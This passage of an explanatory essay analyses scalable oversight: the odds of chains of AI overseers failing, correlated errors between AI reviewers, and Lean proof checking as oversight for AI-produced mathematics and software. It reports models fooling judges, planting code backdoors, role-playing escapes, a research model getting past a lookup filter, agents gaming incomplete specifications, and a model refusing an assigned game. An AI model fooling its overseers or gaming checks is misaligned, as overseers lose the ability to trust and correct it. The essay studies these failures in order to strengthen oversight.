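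Let u be the general gap between the first overseer and the final target. Let v be the domain gap, which is the target's rating as an overseen model minus the first overseer's rating as an overseer. The chain has n equal steps, so each overseer supervises a model u/n general points stronger than itself.

Number the steps from zero and measure game ratings from the first overseer's. By step j, the overseer has moved up j × u/n general points, so its game rating is

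α × j × u/n

The model it oversees is one step further up. Counting down from the target, that model's game rating is

v − β × u + β × (j + 1) × u/n

With both slopes equal to 1, subtracting the first rating from the second leaves

v − u + u/n

The step number j cancels out, so every step is equally hard. The term v − u is the overseen side's advantage when both models have the same general skill. If this term is negative, the game favours the overseer. The term u/n is the overseer's extra disadvantage from overseeing a stronger model, and it shrinks as the chain gets longer.

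One failure anywhere lets an untrustworthy model become the next overseer, so the whole chain succeeds only if every step does. The Elo formula gives each step's chance of success, and if the steps are independent, these chances multiply:

P(n) = 1 / (1 + 10^((v − u + u/n) / 400))^n

The table applies this to a general gap of 400 points, with two different domain gaps.

| Steps | Each step, domain gap 0 | Whole chain, domain gap 0 | Each step, domain gap 400 | Whole chain, domain gap 400 |
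|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% | 24% | 6% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% | 32% | 3% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% | 36% | 2% |

With a domain gap of zero, the game favours the overseer, who would beat an equally skilled opponent 91% of the time. Splitting the capability gap into two steps raises the overall chance of success, because each step becomes easier by enough to outweigh the added chance of failure. Splitting it further doesn't help. With a domain gap of 400, equally skilled models each win half the time. Each step up to a stronger model therefore succeeds less than half the time, however small it is, so adding steps lowers the overall chance of success.

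Because the chances of success at each step multiply, each step in a ten-step chain has to succeed 99.9% of the time for the whole chain to succeed 99% of the time.

The formula also shows that a chain becomes less likely to succeed as the general gap grows. Suppose the game always gives the overseer a 400-point advantage when it and its target are equally capable. With the best number of steps, the chain succeeds 58% of the time when the general gap is 400 points, 33% at 800 and 11% at 1,600. A single step would succeed 9% of the time at 800 points and 0.1% at 1,600. The chain's chance of success therefore falls much more slowly, but still by about two-fifths with each additional 400 points. A chain can stabilize oversight only if the gap stops growing or the overseer's advantage increases.

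### The estimates for the four games

Engels and colleagues used the lines they fitted to each game to estimate how often the best chain would succeed at a general gap of 400 points. The estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. A judge who picked a side at random in Debate would be right 50% of the time, so the Debate estimate is only 1.7 percentage points above chance.

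Wargames had favourable slopes but the lowest estimate. Slopes determine whether the overseer's position improves as both models get better, but not where it starts, so an overseer whose position is improving can still lose nine times out of ten at today's level.

The estimates fall further as the gap grows. The blog version of *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* estimates that the chance of success is near zero at a gap of around 1,000 points, except in Debate, where it levels off at about 50%.

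These numbers are very uncertain because they extrapolate to a 400-point gap, while the tested models' general ratings ran only from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest overseen models barely won more than half their games against the weakest overseers. The 10.0% estimate depends on the steep line continuing beyond the tested range, which it probably wouldn't do for long. The line rose because better models produced working faults more often, and that rate can't exceed 100%. If better models don't also get better at concealment, the real figure could be much higher than 10.0%.

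### Risks that come round again

An AI company wouldn't build one chain and stop. It would face a similar risk with each new generation of models. If every round has a chance p of permanently losing control and the rounds are τ apart, the chance of still having control after a time t is

(1 − p)^(t/τ)

The half-life is the time until that chance falls to 50%:

τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

For example, a company that runs a 1% risk every month has a half-life of 69 months, or nearly six years. If faster research meant it ran the same 1% risk every week, the half-life would be 69 weeks. Faster AI development can therefore make a company less safe even if each model is as safe as the one before.

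The formula assumes that p is constant, in which case the chance of keeping control eventually approaches zero, however small the risk in each round. A widening gap would raise p, and control would then fail sooner. If p falls quickly enough, though, the company might never reach the half-life. For example, if the risk is 10% in the first round and halves in each later round, the chance of keeping control levels off at about 81%.

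### How well do the assumptions hold?

If two oversight steps each succeed 76% of the time and are independent, both succeed 58% of the time. Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from 52% to 76%, depending on how their failures overlap. It is highest when both overseers fail in the same situations, because fewer chains of oversight then fail. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors either build up or fade.

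The formula is pessimistic in that it treats any failure as final. In practice, a later check might reveal that an earlier overseer had approved a bad model, and the company could go back if it had a record of which model influenced which. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends keeping such a record and using independent review, because fixing one model may leave the same fault in its successors.

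*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that a safety assessment can be wrong even when every individual result is right, if the assessors misjudge how far the results depend on one another. For example, ten reassuring tests that share one faulty assumption provide little more evidence than one. It also argues that neither debate nor recursive reward modelling is likely to solve this problem.

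The overseen models were prompted to act as adversaries but weren't trained to win. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play Wargames so often that the researchers left it out. The flat lines for overseen models in Debate and Wargames may therefore show that better models didn't play the role any better when prompted, which is weak evidence about how a model trained for the role would perform. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the strong model learned to fool its judge through training. But training might also improve the overseers, so it isn't clear which side's performance would change more. Engels and colleagues couldn't test the effect of training because many of their models were available only through their owners' services.

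The estimates use Chatbot Arena ratings to measure general skill, but voters may reward a pleasant style as well as ability, and a chatbot's popularity may be a poor guide to whether it can find a fault in a program. This makes the 400-point estimates hard to interpret. The comparison of slopes is more reliable. If Arena points understate real differences in skill by half, both slopes change by the same factor, so the steeper slope remains steeper.

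Role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out, and another AI model decided who won each wargame. The hidden faults were often obvious to humans. The games show that the slopes can go either way, but not which way they go in an AI company's real work.

### Overseers with the same blind spots

A company might try to make each step safer by adding a second overseer, so that the overseen model has to get past both. How much this helps depends on whether the two overseers make the same mistakes. Suppose they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the faulty work they see, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share that both accept:

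p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If each of two AI reviewers misses 10% of faulty refund changes and their errors are unrelated, both miss 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both miss 3.7%. If they make the same mistakes, both miss 10%, and the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

In the two-step chain from before, each overseer fails 24% of the time and the chain succeeds 58% of the time. If each step had two such overseers and an objection from either was enough, the chain would succeed 89% of the time with independent errors, 79% with an error correlation of 0.3, and 64% with a correlation of 0.77. Ignoring extra false alarms, a second overseer is still worth having at moderate correlations.

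Measured error correlations vary a lot between tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. At that level, averaging the three forecasts removes only about 15% of the variance in a single model's errors. For human forecasters, the paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, averaging three people's forecasts would remove more than half of the variance. The difference is large, though the comparison is rough because the human figures come from earlier research on other questions.

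Gorbett and colleagues tested one possible remedy, using models from different developers, on 15 openly available models from five families. The models judged whether statements were true, and the researchers read each model's internal activity with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to pick out signs of truth. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

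The formula shows why changing model families helped so little. For reviewers who each miss 10% of faults, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the share that both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Reducing each reviewer's miss rate from 10% to 8% at the old correlation also cuts it to 3.3%. A company that swaps a good reviewer for a worse one just to get a different brand could easily weaken its oversight.

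#### Finding shared mistakes without an answer key

An overseer can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept the statement that 61 is less than 72, and both also accept the opposite statement, they must share a mistake. Gorbett and colleagues call the rate of such double contradictions the *consistency floor*, because the true rate of shared error can't be lower.

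The lower bound misses errors that models make consistently. If both models reject the true statement and accept the false one, their answers look the same as agreement on the truth. On three of the datasets, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, 8% to 37% of what pairs of models agreed on was false. The contradictions alone could prove only 2% to 11% false. A better-trained overseer contradicts itself less often, so this check may catch a smaller share of the errors as overseers improve.

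#### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reached the same conclusion by measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It also found more agreement between models from the same developer. Neither study includes models from late 2026, so the trend may have changed.

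Models also overrate the answers of similar models. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model graded a small Qwen model and a large Llama model. It marked 71% of the small Qwen's answers correct and 67% of the Llama's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen was right 41% of the time and the Llama 51%, so the judge had ranked them in the wrong order. Across nine judges, models that made similar mistakes to the judge got higher marks than their accuracy justified.

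Fewer errors can get through even when overseers' errors become more correlated. Suppose the two refund reviewers improve until each misses 5% of faults instead of 10%, while their error correlation doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. The share that both miss falls slightly, from 3.7% to 3.1%. But the second reviewer becomes much less useful, catching only 38% of the faults the first one misses, down from 63%. A company that relied more on AI overseers and kept adding them would get less from each one.

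A model's mistakes are less like a person's than like another model's, so a person may be a better second check than another model, even when the person is less accurate. Shi and colleagues found this with Claude Sonnet. The advantage lasts only while people can follow the model's work.

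## Mathematics: proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a program far simpler than an AI system can check a proof that no person has followed. AI systems now solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades, so the skill gap is wide and growing fast. Even so, people can often learn within a day or two whether a solution is correct.

### How a proof checker works

In 2013 Harald Helfgott, a mathematician at France's National Center for Scientific Research, announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes (for example, 11 = 3 + 3 + 5). The first version had problems, and after he repaired it the proof ran to more than 500 pages, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. An ordinary proof leaves out steps that its author considers obvious, and a 500-page proof has many such steps, any of which could be wrong.

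A *formal proof* spells out an argument in full, in steps so basic that a computer can check each one, such as concluding B from A and "A implies B". Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. Its kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects a proof, applies a fixed set of rules that the AI writing the proof can't influence. If any step breaks those rules, the kernel rejects the proof, however able or persuasive its author. Unlike the judge in a debate, the kernel doesn't need an opponent to point out the bad step.

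Unlike the trusted checker in the lag model, the kernel doesn't have to become more capable as AI improves. A company can even have its newest and least trusted model write the formal version of its own proof, because the kernel will reject a proof that contains a mistake or a trick.

### What a person still has to read

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a particular statement, but somebody has to make sure that it is the right statement. Helfgott's theorem could look like this in Lean:

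```
theorem three_primes (n : ℕ) (h₁ : 5 < n) (h₂ : Odd n) :
    ∃ p q r : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ Nat.Prime r ∧ n = p + q + r
```

In the first line, n is an odd natural number greater than 5. The second line is the claim that there are primes p, q and r that add up to n. A mathematician can check these two lines in a minute without reading any of the 500 pages.

Small slips can make the statement worthless. If somebody typed "n % 2 = 2" instead of "Odd n", the theorem would cover only numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 2. No such numbers exist, so Lean would accept a one-line proof. A bad definition can do the same damage less visibly. If "prime" meant "odd" somewhere in the supporting files, the theorem would follow from n = 1 + 1 + (n − 2).

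The audit of a recent proof shows what a careful reader checks. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, which concerns Hilbert spaces (spaces with well-defined lengths and angles). Mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader family, so a formal statement about those would not have been new. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) traced every definition in the statement and confirmed that it was about Hilbert spaces. It also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step. Three independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof, so a bug in one of them is unlikely to have mattered.

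The formal statement may also cover less than the announcement. In December OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is smoothly equivalent to the ordinary sphere. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the proof checked in Lean covers one counterexample. That is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the proof doesn't cover the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

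Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a list of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, had to work out the most sensible version of those that Erdős had stated unclearly. Lean can't determine which version Erdős meant.

### The results of 2026

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved in November with internal Claude models.

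Three other results show how quickly a formal check can follow.

| Result | Developer and date | Formal version |
|---|---|---|
| Local smoothing conjecture | OpenAI, proof found 18 October | Finished the next day |
| VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic, released 23 November | Released with the paper, about 73,000 lines |
| VP ≠ VNP | OpenAI, released about four hours later | Released with the paper, about 440,000 lines |
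| Invariant subspace problem | Anthropic, released 2 December | Released with the paper |

The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, is roughly that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, explains that OpenAI's proof of it also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room it takes to turn a needle in every direction. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025, and OpenAI's proof covers every dimension.

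VP ≠ VNP is a version of P ≠ NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. It reduces to comparing two similar formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There is a fast way to compute the determinant of a large table, and the new proofs show that there is none for the permanent. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) notes that for over forty years nobody could show that the permanent of a table with m rows needs more than about m² × log m operations.

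The invariant subspace problem was whether every bounded linear operator, a rule for moving the points of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, must map some closed subspace other than the single point zero and the whole space into itself. Anthropic's five-page paper constructs an operator with no such subspace.

### Checking got cheaper too

Formal proofs used to be so laborious that mathematicians rarely wrote them. Thakker (2026), in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, cites an older estimate that formalizing one textbook page took 40 hours. At that rate, Anthropic's 70-page paper on VP ≠ VNP would have taken 2,800 hours, or nearly a year and a half of full-time work, and probably longer, because research papers usually skip more steps than textbooks do. Thakker reports that OpenAI needed 17 hours to check its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. He calls this a reduction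 of about four orders of magnitude, but 17 hours of elapsed time, perhaps with many agents running at once, can't be compared directly with 40 hours of one person's labour.

A repeated task gives a fairer measure. In early September 2026, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, producing about 13 million lines of code. By 9 November they could do it in 30 hours, nearly nine times as fast, Quanta Magazine reports. By comparison, time horizons grow about 1.5-fold in two months. Here the overseer's tools improved along with the AI, so in the feedback model, the same progress that raises a also raised h. However, one task can't establish a trend, and the second attempt may have benefited from lessons learned in the first.

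The checker also works on human mathematics. The startup Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages that no one person had fully understood. All the errors were minor and fixable.

Formal checking doesn't yet cover everything AI systems produce. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, though Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

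That last job is tedious but manageable. One of the papers takes 199 pages to prove that the Riemann hypothesis has no exceptions in a large part of the region where it could have failed. The formal statement of this result is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which leaves little room to rig the statement. An overseer who reads nine lines instead of 199 pages can keep up even if the AI's output grows a lot.

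### Correct but not understood

Lean can establish that a theorem is true without showing anyone why. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on OpenAI's solution to one of his favourite problems. She says he found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin".

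Other readers had less trouble. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems, and called the solutions "deeply creative". Readers who already know the techniques in an AI proof can presumably understand it much faster, but no one knows the techniques in all 722 papers. If a specialist needed two weeks to study each paper, studying them all would take about 30 years of one person's working time.

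dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, describes the limit from the inside. AI can often do in minutes what used to take him hours, yet he estimates that it makes him only about 50% more productive. That means he needs two-thirds as long as before for the same output. Even if the AI's share of the work now takes no time at all, the other two-thirds is still his. He thinks doing mathematics has to include understanding it, which caps the speed of anyone who does it. He also thinks people could go a lot faster than they do now before hitting that cap.

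Whether the lack of understanding matters depends on what the overseer needs. In October OpenAI also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long certain problems must take to solve, and checked the proof in Lean. Researchers who relied on the hypothesis in hundreds of papers can accept that it is false and stop using it without following the argument. But finding the faster algorithms that may now be possible depends on the ideas in the proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas behind the October results if they understood them, unless they are happy to leave that work to AI as well.

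OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data". For this release, the company asked outside experts to organise groups to study the results. The experts for the Exponential Time Hypothesis include Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the people who proposed it.

Checking could suffer too, because mathematicians who stop working on proofs may get worse at noticing when a formal statement uses the wrong kind of space. djbinder compares mathematicians' shock with that of Go professionals after AlphaGo, but points out that Go players can keep competing with each other however strong the machines get. A theorem stays proved, so mathematicians have less reason to keep practising on problems that AI has solved. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines a future in which mathematical progress stalls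 even though AI is superhuman at mathematics. He offers this as a story about where some current trends could lead, but is optimistic that mathematicians will adapt.

### A conference changes its rules

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has to deal with all of this on a deadline. It received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. Its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and its public list shows 1,665. If three of the committee's 99 members read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read, compared with 24 at the old volume.

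STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The new rules, which the committee regards as experiments, limit each author to five submissions. Papers are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose how.

Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the main ideas and why they matter. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but according to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits.

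The video serves the same purpose as the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI companies, but it is an easier test to pass because authors can rehearse an AI-written explanation and nobody interrupts with questions. Making the video at least takes authors some effort for every paper, while producing the proofs increasingly doesn't. The rules also can't fix the volume gap. Submissions doubled despite the five-paper limit, and watching every video once would take about 700 hours.

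### From theorems to software

Programs are precise enough for people to prove things about them. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what the specification says. The proof took about 11 person-years, not counting the time spent building tools. At that rate, a proof for the engineer's thousand-line refund change would take one person about 15 months, which no online shop would pay for.

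AI could change this, though the figures from mathematics don't show by how much. If it made proofs about software take a hundredth of the work, the refund change would need about three days. If it instead reduced the work by Thakker's four orders of magnitude, the change would need a quarter of an hour. Shops would then have little reason not to ask their coding agents for a proof with every change.

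The engineer would still need a specification. She might start with the rule that refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid. An agent could write this in Lean as "paid − refunded ≥ 0", which looks right but is useless because Lean's natural numbers don't go below zero. Lean evaluates 30 − 50 as 0, so the statement holds even if a shop refunds $50 on a $30 order. The correct version is "refunded ≤ paid".

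A program that never refunds anybody satisfies the correct version. She therefore has to add that customers with a valid claim get their money, define a valid claim, and say what happens if the bank's system is down or two requests arrive at once. An agent trained to satisfy an incomplete specification would earn full marks for exploiting whatever she left out, much as the model in Kenton and colleagues' experiment exploited its judge.

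Experience with verified systems suggests that the bugs will be in the assumptions behind the proofs. In 2017 Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or produced wrong results. The proofs relied on false assumptions, mostly about the interface between verified and unverified code.

Even so, verification could greatly reduce how much code people need to read. Suppose a specification takes 40 lines for every thousand lines of code. Reading only specifications would cut the engineer's reading 25-fold. If her agents' output doubled every 2.6 months, as commits at Anthropic recently did, that saving would be gone in a year. But many changes make code faster or tidier without altering what it should do. Once she had read the specification, each of these changes would need only a new proof, however many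 the agents sent. New features would still take her time, because each one changes the specification.

### Work that nobody can specify

The case for extending formal checking is strongest where a short rule captures most of what could go wrong, as in payments, encryption and access to confidential files. It could also help to contain AI systems. For the address-lookup filter that OpenAI's research model got past in September, "no forbidden lookup gets through" is the kind of property people can state in a few lines and prove. However, a proof about the filter wouldn't cover a route that its authors hadn't thought of.

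Much of what overseers judge has no rule that a computer can apply. Suppose a manager asks an agent to clear her afternoon. A specification can require that the agent cancel only meetings after noon and write only to the people invited to them. Whether she wanted it to cancel her doctor's appointment depends on things she never said and might not have thought about beforehand. Writing down all her wishes in advance would take her longer than clearing the afternoon herself.

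A program can partly check some policy advice. If an AI system recommends a rent subsidy, a program can check the budget's arithmetic, but not whether landlords will respond by raising rents, or whether that would be acceptable in exchange for fewer evictions. Research plans are hard to check for the same reason, since Lean can confirm that an AI system has proved a theorem but not that the theorem was worth proving. AI models are also weaker at such judgments, where feedback is slow.

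The objection to using formal methods in these areas is that people may treat the part they can prove as the whole job. A rent policy with a verified budget looks more trustworthy than one without, even if the mistake is in the forecast. An organisation could avoid some of this by listing next to each proof what it assumes and leaves out. It could then use the time saved on arithmetic to question the forecast, which still requires people who know about landlords.
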